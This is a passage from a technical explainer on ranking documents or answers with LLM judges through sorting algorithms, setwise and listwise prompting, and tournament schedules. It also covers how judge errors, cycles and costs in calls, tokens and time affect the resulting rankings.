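Batching changes which algorithm looks best. Without it, heapsort needs slightly fewer inferences than quicksort. At a batch size of 2, quicksort needs about 44% fewer than heapsort, because it can batch its comparisons with a pivot. At 128, quicksort needs only about 12 inferences per query, roughly one for each round of splitting. Wisznia and colleagues treat heapsort as strictly sequential, which is slightly unfair because separate branches of the heap can be built in parallel, although the top documents must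 still be removed one at a time.

On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, quicksort with batches of 128 ran 5.52 times faster than heapsort, averaged over six BEIR collections with Flan-T5-L. With batches of 2, quicksort was slower, averaging 27.6 seconds against 25.0 for heapsort, even though it used little more than half as many inferences. Fewer inferences don't guarantee a shorter run, so it is worth timing a real run before choosing an algorithm by its inference count. The useful batch size also depends on the hardware. In single-pass tests, throughput on the A100 kept rising up to 128 prompts, while on two consumer cards it levelled off between 32 and 64.

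The faster run also produced worse rankings. Across the six collections, the quicksort that Wisznia and colleagues timed averaged 43.5 on NDCG@10 and heapsort averaged 47.0, though they describe the quality as similar. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the scores were 57.9 and 67.5. Using the median of three candidates as the pivot raised quicksort's average to 45.2. The gap comes from the algorithm rather than from batching, which changes neither the comparisons nor their results. In quicksort, a single wrong comparison with a pivot puts a document in the wrong group.

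Caching works best for bubble sort, because it often compares the same neighbouring documents again in later passes. Caching cut bubble sort's inferences by 46% on average. In the TREC DL 2019 example, that still leaves 545 inferences, more than twice as many as heapsort. A cache is guaranteed to leave the ranking unchanged only if the judge gives the same verdict each time it compares a pair. If the program randomizes the display order, a second call on a pair might give the opposite verdict, but the cache reuses the first.

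Sending 99 pivot comparisons at once may take little longer than sending one, but it doesn't reduce the API bill. Zhao and colleagues point out that the cost of a hosted model depends on the number of input and output tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text. Each of the 99 prompts still contains the instructions, the query and two documents, and the provider bills for all of them. Reusing a cached verdict adds no charge because it requires no call.

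The choice of algorithm therefore depends on whether money or time is more limited. The cheapest ways to find the top ten are heapsort, partial quicksort and insertion into a good starting order, which each take about 100 to 300 comparisons. When a user is waiting, quicksort is the better sort, and comparing all pairs in parallel is faster still if the budget covers it.

### Calls that take more than two items

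A judge can also compare more than two items in one call. In Zhuang and colleagues' version, called setwise prompting, the model sees several documents and names the most relevant one. The rest of the sorting algorithm stays almost the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) explains that in setwise heapsort, each item in the tree has c items directly below it instead of two, which makes the tree flatter, and one call compares an item with all the items directly below it.

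If each item can have up to three items below it, our eight answers form a tree with 5 at the top, 2, 7 and 1 below it, 8, 3 and 6 below 2, and 4 below 7. In one call, the LLM judges 4 better than 7, so 4 moves up. In another, it judges 2 better than 8, 3 and 6. In a third, it compares 5 with 2, 4 and 1 and picks 1, which moves to the top. Two more calls find the second-best answer. Finding the best two takes five calls in total, compared with the 15 that ordinary heapsort took.

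When the provider exposes the probabilities behind the answer, Setwise prompting can also order a whole group in one pass, without the model writing out a list. Zhuang and colleagues do this by sorting the documents by the probability the model assigns to each one's label being the best. *Beyond Reproducibility* confirmed their findings on quality and efficiency and added a variant, Setwise Insertion, that skips comparisons by trusting the initial ranking, similar to inserting documents into a running top ten.

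In listwise prompting, the judge writes out a full order of the items it sees. The usual way to cover a long list is to slide a window from the bottom to the top. The judge ranks the m documents in the window, the window moves up by half its length, and the judge ranks again, so the better half of each window keeps moving up. Zhao and colleagues replaced this with a merge sort. With room for four answers per call, two calls sort the eight answers in our example into two runs, 1-2-5-7 and 3-4-6-8. The third call takes the best two of each run and ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4. The program outputs 1 and 2, which uses up both answers taken from the first run, so it adds that run's next two before calling the judge again. The full order takes five calls.

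*LISTK* (Shin, Chang and Nargesian, 2026) presents the most developed set of listwise sorts, designed for database queries over thousands of documents. One of its algorithms is a knockout tournament with several items per match. With four answers per call, answers 1 and 3 win their groups and 1 wins the final. Only 2 and 3 can be second, because they have lost only to 1. One more call compares them, so finding the best two takes four calls in total.

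Another ListK algorithm is quicksort with several pivots. Suppose 2 and 6 are the pivots. One call ranks them against each other, and three parallel calls each rank both pivots with two more answers. This splits the list into 1, then 3, 4 and 5, then 7 and 8, and two more parallel calls finish the order. More pivots split the list more finely but leave less room for new items in each call. For a list of N items, L items per call and P pivots, the expected number of calls for a full sort is about

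$$\frac{N \log N}{(L-P)\,\log(P+1)}$$

plus a term that grows in proportion to N. For 20 items per call, the best number of pivots is six, so that each call places 14 new items into seven groups.

ListK can also filter the list first. It shuffles the documents into groups of 20, ranks each group and keeps only the top few. With 5,183 documents, keeping only the best document from each group preserves about 98% of the top ten on average, because two of them rarely land in the same group. With 100 documents, the same filter would leave only five, so at least half of the top ten would be lost.

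Shin and colleagues tested ListK on 25 SciFact queries, each over all 5,183 documents. It was up to 7.42 times faster than earlier methods, with competitive accuracy. Only one earlier method, a pairwise sort with Qwen3-8B, produced a slightly better top ten, and it was far slower. But on a full sort of 256 film reviews, pairwise quicksort was more accurate than the listwise sorts. Longer lists made the order within the top ten worse, so ListK re-sorts its final ten by pairwise comparison, which adds at most 4% to the running time. The fastest list size was about 20.

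These results depend on RankZephyr, a small model trained specifically to rank lists. When Shin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B or Zephyr-7B without such training, accuracy collapsed. In 2023, Qin and colleagues similarly found that Flan-UL2 rarely returned a usable list. Size seems to matter, because larger general models have since ranked lists of 20 and even 100 documents reasonably well. It is worth testing a current model on short lists of known order before adopting the recommended list size or concluding that the model can't rank lists.

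### Why call counts mislead across prompt sizes

Setwise heapsort makes five calls where ordinary heapsort makes 15, but it uses more than a third as much text, because a call with four answers contains about twice as much text as a call with two. In *JointRank*, Dedov (2025) ran setwise heapsort on TREC DL 2019 with up to 20 documents per call. It needed 20 calls per query, about a twelfth of the 242 comparisons that Wisznia and colleagues counted for the pairwise version. Documents in these tests took about 100 tokens each, so 242 pairwise prompts, each with 50 tokens of instructions, would use about 60,000 tokens. The 20 setwise calls used 39,910 prompt tokens, about a third fewer.

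Running time is not proportional to the number of calls. By Shin and colleagues' formula, a knockout with 20 documents per match needs about 280 calls to find the top ten of 5,183. A pairwise method needs more than 5,000, because it has to compare nearly every document with a pivot at least once. Yet pairwise sorting with the same ranking model took only about twice as long as ListK. Short prompts run quickly and can share hardware efficiently, while very long ones are disproportionately slow.

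Calls also differ in how much information they can provide. Comparing a pair has two possible outcomes, naming the best of 20 items has 20, and ranking all 20 has about 2.4 billion billion. Sorting 100 items requires at least 525 halvings of the possible orders, and these calls provide at most 1, 4.3 and 61 halvings, respectively. *BlitzRank* (2026) cites a theoretical result that full rankings of k items reduce the number of calls by a factor of about k log k compared with naming only the winner. That benefit assumes the model ranks 20 items as reliably as it picks a winner, but the ListK results suggest that its rankings are slightly less reliable. Writing out 20 labels also takes longer than writing one.

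A fair comparison between methods with different prompt sizes should include input tokens, output tokens, waiting time and ranking quality, all measured on the same items. The number of calls is useful only for comparing methods whose calls are similar.

### Ranking every group in a single pass

Every sort described so far has to wait for some verdicts before it can choose the next comparison. Dedov's JointRank avoids this wait by fixing all its comparisons in advance. It divides the items into overlapping groups, has the judge rank all the groups in parallel, and then combines the results. The method is similar to comparing random pairs, but uses listwise judgments.

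The simplest way to form the groups is to shuffle the list several times, join the shuffled copies end to end and cut the result into equal pieces. Four shuffles of 100 documents cut into pieces of 20 give 20 groups, with each document in four of them. A tidier way is to arrange the 100 documents in a 10 by 10 grid and use each row and each column as a group. Each document then shares a group with 18 others, and no two documents share more than one group.

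Each group's order implies a verdict on every pair within it, so 20 groups of 20 yield 3,800 pairwise verdicts. Dedov combines these into one ranking with PageRank, an algorithm originally for ranking web pages, in which an item scores highly if it beats other high-scoring items. In simulations with an error-free judge and the 10 by 10 grid, PageRank reached an NDCG@10 of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for simple win rates. The top ten was still noticeably wrong despite perfect verdicts, because only 18% of pairs had been compared directly.

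The Bradley-Terry model scored just 0.06 in the same simulation. With an error-free judge, the item scores it estimates grow without limit unless the fit penalises large ones, so this result is weak evidence of how a penalised fit would perform.

Dedov then compared JointRank with other methods on TREC DL 2019, with Mistral-24B as the judge and BM25's top 100 documents as the input. Top-down partitioning, one of the methods in the table, is a listwise relative of quicksort. It ranks the first 20 documents, uses the one ranked tenth as a pivot, and ranks the remaining documents in parallel groups that each include the pivot. Only documents ranked above the pivot remain candidates.

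| Method | Calls | Prompt tokens | Seconds | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call with all 100 documents | 1 | 10,286 | 2 | 61.8 |
| Top-down partitioning | 8 | 18,277 | 4 | 69.8 |
| Sliding window of 20 | 9 | 22,738 | 5 | 65.9 |
| Setwise heapsort | 20 | 39,910 | 8 | 71.7 |
| JointRank | 20 | 50,600 | 2 | 69.1 |

JointRank and setwise heapsort both make 20 calls, but JointRank finishes in a quarter of the time. It takes no longer than the single-call method, though it uses five times as many tokens. The test set has only 43 queries, so quality differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

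JointRank's advantage is clearest when the starting list is long and in no useful order. Dedov shuffled the top 1,000 documents and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model, with up to 100 documents per call. Ranking all 1,000 in a single call instead scored 57.7 and took 21 seconds. JointRank scored 70.9 in 8 seconds, using about three times as many tokens as the single call. Top-down partitioning scored 71.4 in 14 seconds and used little more than a third of JointRank's tokens. On eight BEIR collections, top-down partitioning again scored higher (53.5 against 51.4) but took about twice as long (4.8 seconds against 2.3).

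Adapting to earlier verdicts therefore saved tokens but took a few seconds longer. An adaptive sort is the cheaper choice for an overnight job that ranks thousands of items, where the extra seconds don't matter. JointRank makes sense when someone is waiting for the answer, provided the API allows enough simultaneous calls. Dedov suspects that the provider's rate limits slowed some of the runs.

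## What wrong and circular judgements do to a sort

A sort saves calls by skipping every pair whose order it can infer, so it can't detect a wrong inference. A mistaken verdict therefore spreads to pairs the judge never compared, and the error isn't visible in the finished list.

### One wrong verdict on eight items

The eight answers from the previous section, numbered from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), start in the order 5, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3, 6, 4. Quicksort compares the pivot, 5, with the other seven. If the judge wrongly prefers 5 to 1 but makes no other mistake, answer 1 joins 6, 7 and 8 in the lower group, where it beats 7 and 6 and ranks first. The final order is 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, 8, with the best answer fifth, below three answers it was never compared with. If we wanted only the top four, quicksort would ignore the lower group and miss the best answer.

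In bubble sort, the same mistake moves the best answer down one place, compared with four in quicksort. The first pass carries 1 past 7 and 2 until it loses to 5 and stays second. Later passes stop below the top place, so the final order is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8. Four pairs are in the wrong order, as in quicksort. If every pass ran to the top, the sort would compare 5 and 1 again. It could then recover completely, but only if the program had not cached the first verdict and the judge gave a different one.

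In merge sort, one wrong verdict can move a whole block of answers. Suppose one half of the list produces the runs 1-2 and 7-8, and the judge wrongly prefers 7 to 1. The merged run is 7-1-2-8. In the final merge with 3-4-5-6, the judge correctly prefers each of those four to 7, and the program then appends 7-1-2-8 unchanged. The result is 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 1, 2, 8, with ten of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. The judge never compared 1 or 2 with 3, 4, 5 or 6, because 7 was ahead of them in the merged run.

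### How the damage grows

For quicksort, the average damage is easy to calculate. With random pivots, it compares two items d places apart with probability 2/(d+1), because one of them has to be the first pivot drawn from the d+1 items between and including them. If that verdict is wrong and all others are right, the misplaced item lands next to the pivot and d pairs end up in the wrong order. On average, then, a wrong answer to that question costs

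$$\frac{2}{d+1} \times d = \frac{2d}{d+1}$$

pairs, which is one pair for neighbours and nearly two for items far apart. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* gives the same limit of two, counting a wrong answer as harmless if the sort never asks the question. If the judge would be wrong on each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs with a small probability p, independently, the expected number of misordered pairs is therefore about n²p.

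The number of misordered pairs and the total number of pairs both grow with the square of n, so the share of misordered pairs stays at roughly 2p, where p is the judge's error rate. For 100 items and an error rate of 1%, the exact sum is about 93 misordered pairs out of 4,950, compared with about 50 wrong verdicts if the judge answered every pair once.

The formula holds only while errors are rare enough not to interact. The same paper simulated higher error rates on a related task, deciding which of 100 records describe the same thing, when all of them did. At an error rate of 10%, the formula predicts that comparing one record with all the others first, much as quicksort uses a pivot, will wrongly separate 19.8% of pairs. In the simulation, the figure was 17.4%. Asking about pairs in random order and skipping those already implied wrongly separated 45.8%, because it built longer chains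 of inference, and a single error breaks a chain.

Quicksort does better if the judge errs mostly on close pairs, as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) uses a theorem by Nir Ailon that, when verdicts follow this model, quicksort places one answer above another with exactly the probability that it would win a direct comparison, even if the two are never compared. An inferred order is then as reliable as a single verdict, and a wrong verdict no longer misorders two pairs on average. For 100 answers spaced 0.1 apart in score, one quicksort leaves about 586 pairs, or 12%, in the wrong order. Comparing all pairs and counting wins does better because it combines 99 verdicts on each answer.

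Maystre and Grossglauser also bound how far items end up from their true ranks. For any pattern of errors, the total displacement in quicksort's output is at most twice the sum of the rank distances between the misjudged pairs. In the eight-answer example, the wrong verdict involved answers four places apart, and the total displacement was eight. Merge sort has no such guarantee. In the block example, the wrong verdict involved answers six places apart, and the total was 20. Under the Bradley-Terry model with evenly spread scores, quicksort's total displacement grows only in proportion to n, and the largest displacement of any item grows with log n.

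Whether an LLM judge's errors fall off this way depends on what causes them. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues found that Flan-T5-XL's reversal rate was almost the same for documents close together in the keyword ranking as for documents far apart. A constant error rate may be the more realistic assumption for a judge like that.

### How often judges are circular

A cycle is harder to deal with than a wrong verdict, because no order agrees with all the verdicts in it. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A sort that compares A with B and B with C returns A, B, C, while one that compares B with C and C with A returns B, C, A. Neither makes the third comparison, so the result depends on the starting order or the choice of pivot. Quicksort always finishes, however inconsistent the verdicts are.

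Xu and colleagues counted how many of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, produced intransitive verdicts when a judge compared three models in pairs. They did this for four sets of three models, with the models closer in quality in some sets than in others.

| Models A, B and C | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A far above B, B far above C | 3.98% | 21.37% |
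| A far above B, B close to C | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| A close to B, B far above C | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, intransitive verdicts were most common when all three models being compared were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the models' similarity in quality made little difference. Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5-Turbo's high rates of intransitive verdicts mainly to position bias.

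Some of these cases may be noise. If a judge flipped a coin on every pair, with no ties allowed, a quarter of all triples would be cycles. Even verdicts that follow the Bradley-Terry model produce cycles. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, about 11% of triples are cycles, even though the underlying order is A, B, C. A rate of a few per cent is therefore not evidence that the judge has stable circular preferences. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes has them, because intransitive cases remained on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts.

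Averaging over instructions removes most of the inconsistency. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and averaged both presentation orders, they found no cycles between models, though smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the ranked models, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Opus, but it won 72%. Sorting whole models on hundreds of prompts is thus much safer than sorting individual answers.

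*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher figure, 67.96% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, but uses a different measure. It reports the share of responses that belong to a group in which a chain of preferences leads from every member to every other. One verdict can put a whole list into such a group. If a judge orders 14 responses perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, all 14 belong to the group, but only 12 of the 364 possible triples, or 3.3%, form cycles. Ties also enlarge the groups, because *ELSPR* treats a tie as a preference in both directions.

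They also tested whether a more consistent judge is a better one. They removed the training verdicts that conflicted with a repaired order, about a fifth of the total, and trained a small Qwen2.5 model on the rest. Its non-transitivity fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but its agreement with human evaluators rose by only 0.6%.

These judges date from between 2023 and early 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current judges. The five 2026 LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly reacted to the order of the answers, which should remove one source of cycles. *BlitzRank* still found cycles in its 2026 tests and attributes them to documents that are hard to tell apart. It makes sense to measure the rate for the judge and items being used. Comparing all 190 pairs among 20 typical items gives 1,140 triples to check, although these overlap and so provide less evidence than 1,140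 independent triples.

### Sorting several times and pooling the verdicts

The simplest repair is to sort more than once. Maystre and Grossglauser recommend the following procedure:

1. Sort the items with quicksort, choosing the pivots at random, and save every verdict.
2. Sort them again with new random pivots, and repeat until the budget runs out, even if this cuts the last sort short.
3. Discard the sorted lists and fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the saved verdicts.
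4. Rank the items by their fitted scores.

A wrong verdict no longer determines where an item goes. In the eight-answer example, answer 1's loss to answer 5 would be one of several results, and a second sort with answer 3 as the pivot would add a win over answer 3, which the first sort never compared with answer 1. The sorting algorithm only selects the pairs, and it selects them well because many of its comparisons are between items close in rank.

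Maystre and Grossglauser tested repeated sorting against randomly chosen pairs and against methods that calculate the most informative pair at every step. On a ranking of 100 kinds of sushi, with verdicts drawn from the preferences of 5,000 people, repeated sorting matched the best of those methods after about 1,000 comparisons. It selected 10,000 pairs in a fraction of a second, while the methods that maintain a full probability distribution over the scores took several hours. On 6,120 animated images, with verdicts simulated from a fitted model, repeated merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs to reach the same accuracy. After a million comparisons, the random design's total ranking error was 14% larger than quicksort's and 23% larger than merge sort's. Merge sort did better than quicksort despite lacking a guarantee, so that lack needn't matter in practice.

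In one respect, these tests make an LLM judge look better than it would be. Asking about the same two sushi again could bring in another person's opinion, while an LLM judge will mostly give the same verdict. Quicksort always compares items that end up next to each other in the ranking, so every new sort repeats many of the same close pairs. With 100 items and consistent verdicts, about 240 of the 648 comparisons in the second sort repeat pairs from the first. For those pairs, the program should reverse the display order or, if it already has both orders, reuse the result.

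It also makes sense to limit the number of sorts, since seven quicksorts of 100 items take about 4,500 comparisons, nearly as many as comparing every pair. Maystre and Grossglauser prove that combining enough sorts gets almost every item's rank exactly right, but the number of sorts their proof requires grows with the fifth power of log n. For 100 items that is about 2,000 sorts, ignoring constant factors. The evidence that the method is practical therefore comes from the experiments with a handful of sorts.

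### Keeping both options open during a merge

Another repair is to delay a decision when the judge is unsure. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, do this in a method called PAIRS, which is a merge sort that uses the judge's probabilities as well as its verdicts. It looks for the ranking with the highest likelihood, which they define as the product of the probabilities for neighbouring items:

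$$L(\pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{N-1} P(\pi_i \text{ beats } \pi_{i+1})$$

Here πᵢ is the item in place i. Ordinary merge sort always takes the preferred item and never reconsiders. PAIRS can instead keep several partly merged lists at once, a technique called beam search:

1. For each partial list, the judge compares the best remaining items of the two runs.
2. The program calculates the entropy of the verdict, −P log P − (1−P) log(1−P), which is highest when P is 0.5.
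3. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program makes two copies of the partial list and adds a different item to each. Otherwise it adds only the preferred item.
4. It ranks the partial lists by likelihood, keeps the best few and continues. When the merge is complete, it returns the list with the highest likelihood.

This can repair the merge that moved a whole block. Suppose the judge gave 7 only a 55% chance of beating 1, so the program keeps both options. The list that starts with 7 becomes 7-1-2-8. If the judge gives 1 a 70% chance against 2, and 2 a 95% chance against 8, the likelihood of this list is 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.37. The list that starts with 1 becomes 1-2-7-8. With a 90% chance for 2 against 7 and a 70% chance for 7 against 8, its likelihood is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.44. PAIRS returns this second list, which is correct, because its likelihood is higher. This merge needs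 one extra comparison.

If the judge is always confident, PAIRS makes no more comparisons than an ordinary merge sort, on the order of N log N. With a wide beam and no threshold, the number approaches N². For long lists, Liu and colleagues rank a sample first and then place each remaining item by binary search, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to N. A mistake in ranking the sample can then put many later items in the wrong place.

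PAIRS helps only with errors that the judge makes with low confidence. If the judge had given 7 a 95% chance of beating 1, the program would have dropped the correct list at once. The method also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which show little uncertainty when the judge reasons before its verdict.

### Treating cycles as ties

*BlitzRank*, from February 2026, relies on transitivity more than a sort does, but it also has a rule for cycles. It records verdicts as arrows in a graph. If a chain of arrows leads from A to C, it counts A as better than C without another judge call. It is designed for calls that rank several items at once, so one call with 20 documents adds 190 arrows.

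For each item, the program counts how many others are known to be better and how many are known to be worse. An item's place is settled when the two counts add up to the number of other items. The program stops when the current top-k are all settled. Until then, it has the judge rank the unsettled items with the fewest others known to be better. On the classic puzzle of finding the three fastest of 25 horses when only five can race at a time, this rule takes seven races, the known minimum. Finding the single best of 100 documents takes at most six calls with 20 documents each.

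If the arrows form a cycle, *BlitzRank* treats all the items in it as tied. Suppose a beats b, c and d, those three form a cycle, and each of them beats e. The output has three tiers, with b, c and d sharing the middle one. If a search engine needs an order within a tier, it can use the original ranking. When the judge really can't tell items apart, a tie is more accurate than the arbitrary order a sort would return.

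Under this rule, a single bad verdict can merge items that differ widely in quality. If earlier calls have established the order of eight answers from 1 to 8 and a later call places 8 above 1, all eight become one tier. The rule also detects only some of the cycles. With two items per call, *BlitzRank* always picks two that no chain of arrows connects, so the new arrow can never close a loop, and the program detects no more cycles than an ordinary sort does. A contradiction can appear only with larger groups, when a call includes two items whose order the program has already inferred.

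In tests on 14 search collections with five LLMs, *BlitzRank* matched or exceeded the ranking quality of comparable methods while using 25 to 40% fewer tokens. It nearly matched the quality of pairwise reranking with a seventh of the tokens. Its proof that the top-k are correct assumes that the judge has a fixed preference for each pair. Even then, the proof guarantees only that the output matches the judge's preferences, not that the judge prefers the better documents.

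### What noisy-sorting theory guarantees

If a judge errs with a fixed probability, the theoretical guarantees for a sort depend on whether asking about the same pair again gives an independent answer.

If it does, an algorithm can recover the exact order. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) shows that the number of comparisons needed still grows only as n log n, and that the chance of any mistake goes to zero as the list grows. A verdict with error rate p carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of the error. At an error rate of 10% that is 0.53 bits, so the minimum for 100 items rises from 525 comparisons to about 990. At 20% it is about 1,890. The best algorithm in the paper needs about twice the minimum on very long lists. Repeating every comparison in a merge sort a fixed number of times and taking the majority verdict doesn't achieve this, because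 a longer list has more places where the majority can be wrong.

An LLM judge violates the assumption behind this guarantee because its errors are largely persistent. Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel studied persistent errors in 2008, assuming that each pair gets only one answer, which is wrong with a small constant probability. As Maystre and Grossglauser summarise the result, a nearly optimal ranking needs only slightly more than n comparisons, larger by a factor of some power of log n. The exact order cannot be recovered, because the direct verdict is almost the only evidence about which of two neighbouring items is better. A constant share of neighbours will therefore end up the wrong way round.

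Persistent errors therefore do not rule out a good approximate ranking. But Braverman and Mossel still assume that errors on different pairs are independent, and an LLM judge's errors often share a cause. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* shows how much this can matter for a program that groups citation records by paper. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered 6.6% of the program's questions wrongly. When the program asked about the most similar records first, each wrong answer led to 0.85 wrong pairs in the final grouping. With the same number of errors spread at random within each group, the figure rose to 3.48. The real errors did less damage because the model was more accurate on the similar records that the program asked about first.

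Errors with a shared cause can also produce a ranking that is consistent but wrong. When a judge overrates a padded answer, all of that answer's undeserved wins can fit a single order, so *BlitzRank* may find no cycle and PAIRS may have no uncertainty to act on. Sorting again with the same judge will confirm the wrong order.

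## Knockout and Swiss schedules

Organisers of sports competitions, like people ranking texts with an LLM judge, have too many competitors for all of them to meet, and single results are partly luck. Two of their schedules suit an LLM judge, with each match being one comparison. A knockout eliminates the loser of every match, while a Swiss tournament keeps everyone in and pairs competitors with similar records.

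### Finding a winner by knockout

Every match in a knockout eliminates one item, so N items need N−1 matches to produce a winner. For 100 items, that is 99 matches over seven rounds, and all the matches in a round can run at once. If a round has an odd number of items, one of them advances without a match (a bye).

Suppose our eight answers enter the draw in the same order as before (5, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3, 6, 4) and the judge is always right. The first round pairs neighbours, and 2, 1, 3 and 4 win. In the semifinals, 1 beats 2 and 3 beats 4, and 1 then beats 3 in the final. The knockout finds the best answer in seven matches, but the losing finalist is only the third best. Answer 2 lost to 1 in the semifinals because they were in the same half of the draw.

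Two more matches fix this. As in ListK's knockout, only an item that lost to the winner can be second, which here means 7, 2 or 3. Answer 2 beats 7 and then 3. In general, the winner has beaten at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ opponents (the brackets mean rounding up), and a small knockout among them takes one match fewer than that. With correct verdicts, finding the best two therefore takes at most

$$(N-1) + (\lceil \log_2 N \rceil - 1) = N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil - 2$$

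matches, or 105 for 100 items. For eight items it takes nine, one fewer than quicksort, the cheapest of the five sorts for this task.

Seeding uses a rough earlier ranking to keep strong items apart. The ranking can come from a keyword search or from one direct score per item. With eight items, the usual bracket puts 1 against 8 and 4 against 5 in one half, and 3 against 6 and 2 against 7 in the other, so the top two seeds can meet only in the final. In a random draw of 64 items, the two best land in different halves only 51% of the time.

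One upset can change places throughout the bracket. If the judge wrongly prefers 7 to 1 in the first round of the random draw above, answer 2 wins the tournament. Answer 1, the best, shares fifth place with 5, 6 and 8, while 7, the second worst, reaches the semi-finals and shares third place with 4. The extra matches for second place don't help answer 1, because they include only answers that lost to the winner, and 1 lost to 7.

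### How often the best item survives

Suppose the judge has an 80% chance of picking the better item in each match. The best of 64 items has to win six rounds, so it wins the knockout with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Taking the majority of three verdicts raises the judge's accuracy to 89.6% per match if the errors are independent.

| Plan for 64 items | Judge calls | Chance that the best item wins |
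|---|---|---|
| One verdict per match | 63 | 26% |
| Best of three in the last three rounds only | Up to 77 | 37% |
| Best of three in every round | Up to 189 | 52% |
| Best of nine in every round | Up to 567 | 89% |

Stopping a best-of-three match as soon as two verdicts agree reduces the number of calls from 189 to about 146 on average. Repeating verdicts only in the last three rounds takes far fewer calls than repeating them in every round, because those three rounds contain only seven matches.

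These gains mostly disappear if the same judge supplies all three verdicts, because an LLM judge that gets a pair wrong tends to get it wrong again. The chance of winning then stays close to 26%. Three different judges would come closer to the table's figures, provided they don't share the same biases. Assuming 80% accuracy in every round is also a simplification. A judge is usually more accurate in the early rounds of a seeded bracket, where the gaps in quality are large, and less accurate near the end, where the items are close and a wrong verdict does little harm.

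Double elimination removes an item only after its second loss. It takes 2N−2 or 2N−1 matches, about twice as many as a knockout, and gives the best item a second chance against a new opponent. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four other schedules for training AI agents. The judge ranks a group of attempts at the same task, such as planning a trip, and the training algorithm rewards the better attempts. With random draws, strong attempts often knocked each other out early in both single and double elimination.

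They solved this by seeding the knockout. The agent makes one attempt at temperature 0, and the judge compares every other attempt with that one. The resulting scores set the seeds. For 16 attempts, this takes 15 matches for the seeding and 15 for the bracket, compared with 120 for all pairs. Zhang and colleagues report almost the same accuracy as with all pairs. Their judge scores each attempt as well as picking a winner, and average scores break ties between attempts eliminated in the same round. Half of the attempts are eliminated in the first round, so average scores alone determine the order of the lower half. A later training method, *ArenaFlow* (2026), uses the same kind of bracket and converts the final places into evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, so errors in the lower places also affect what the agent learns.

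### Using the scores from every match

A knockout can also produce grades. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025), the judge scores both answers in each match, and the higher-scoring answer advances. An answer's final grade is the average of all its scores. The method draws pairs at random, and its debiased version averages the scores from both display orders.

They tested this on 1,120 answers to university exam questions and 2,100 machine translations, with three Llama models as judges. The table shows the correlation with human grades when the judge scored each answer alone and when it used the debiased knockout.

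| Judge | Exam answers, scored alone | Exam answers, knockout | Translations, scored alone | Translations, knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.400 | 0.443 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.365 | 0.558 | 0.187 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.615 | 0.648 | 0.397 | 0.268 |

The average correlation across these tests and one on whole exams rose from 0.405 to 0.475, or to 0.441 when each match used only one display order. The exception was the largest judge on translations, which did much better when it scored each translation alone. Sandan and colleagues suggest that the task was simple enough for a large model to do without comparisons, and that a second translation only added noise.

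It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the knockout. The grades might improve because the judge sees two answers at once, or because the method averages several scores. One attempt to separate these effects compared answers eliminated in the first round with answers that got further. On the exams, grades for the answers that got further agreed better with the human grades (0.56 against 0.48), but on translations they agreed less well (0.15 against 0.23). Better answers get further, so the groups also differ in quality, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of extra matches. Giving every answer the same number of random opponents would be a better test.

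### The Swiss system

In each round, a Swiss tournament pairs items with equal or similar numbers of wins. It avoids rematches and eliminates no items. After about log₂ N rounds, only one item is normally still unbeaten. For 100 items, seven rounds of 50 matches make 350 comparisons, 7% of all pairs. The matches within a round can run in parallel, so the program waits for results only seven times.

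The same eight answers, with a judge that is always right, could play four rounds as follows. The winner of each match comes first.

| Round | Matches | Wins so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–5, 1–7, 3–8, 4–6 | One: 1, 2, 3, 4. None: 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–7, 6–8 | Two: 1, 3. One: 2, 4, 5, 6. None: 7, 8 |
| 3 | 1–3, 2–6, 4–5, 7–8 | Three: 1. Two: 2, 3, 4. One: 5, 6, 7. None: 8 |
| 4 | 1–4, 2–3, 5–8, 6–7 | Four: 1. Three: 2. Two: 3, 4, 5, 6. One: 7. None: 8 |

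From the third round, the ban on rematches limits the pairings. In round four, for example, answer 1 has to be paired with answer 4 because it has already been compared with the other two answers that have two wins. After 16 comparisons, the first two and last two places are correct, and the middle four answers are tied. Merge sort produced the complete order with 17 comparisons, so the Swiss system has little advantage when the judge is perfect.

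A seven-round Swiss tournament of 100 items uses 350 comparisons, but fully ordering the items takes at least 525. Each item finishes with between zero and seven wins, so many items tie. About 27 finish with three wins and another 27 with four. A tournament of this length is suitable for choosing a shortlist or grouping items into tiers.

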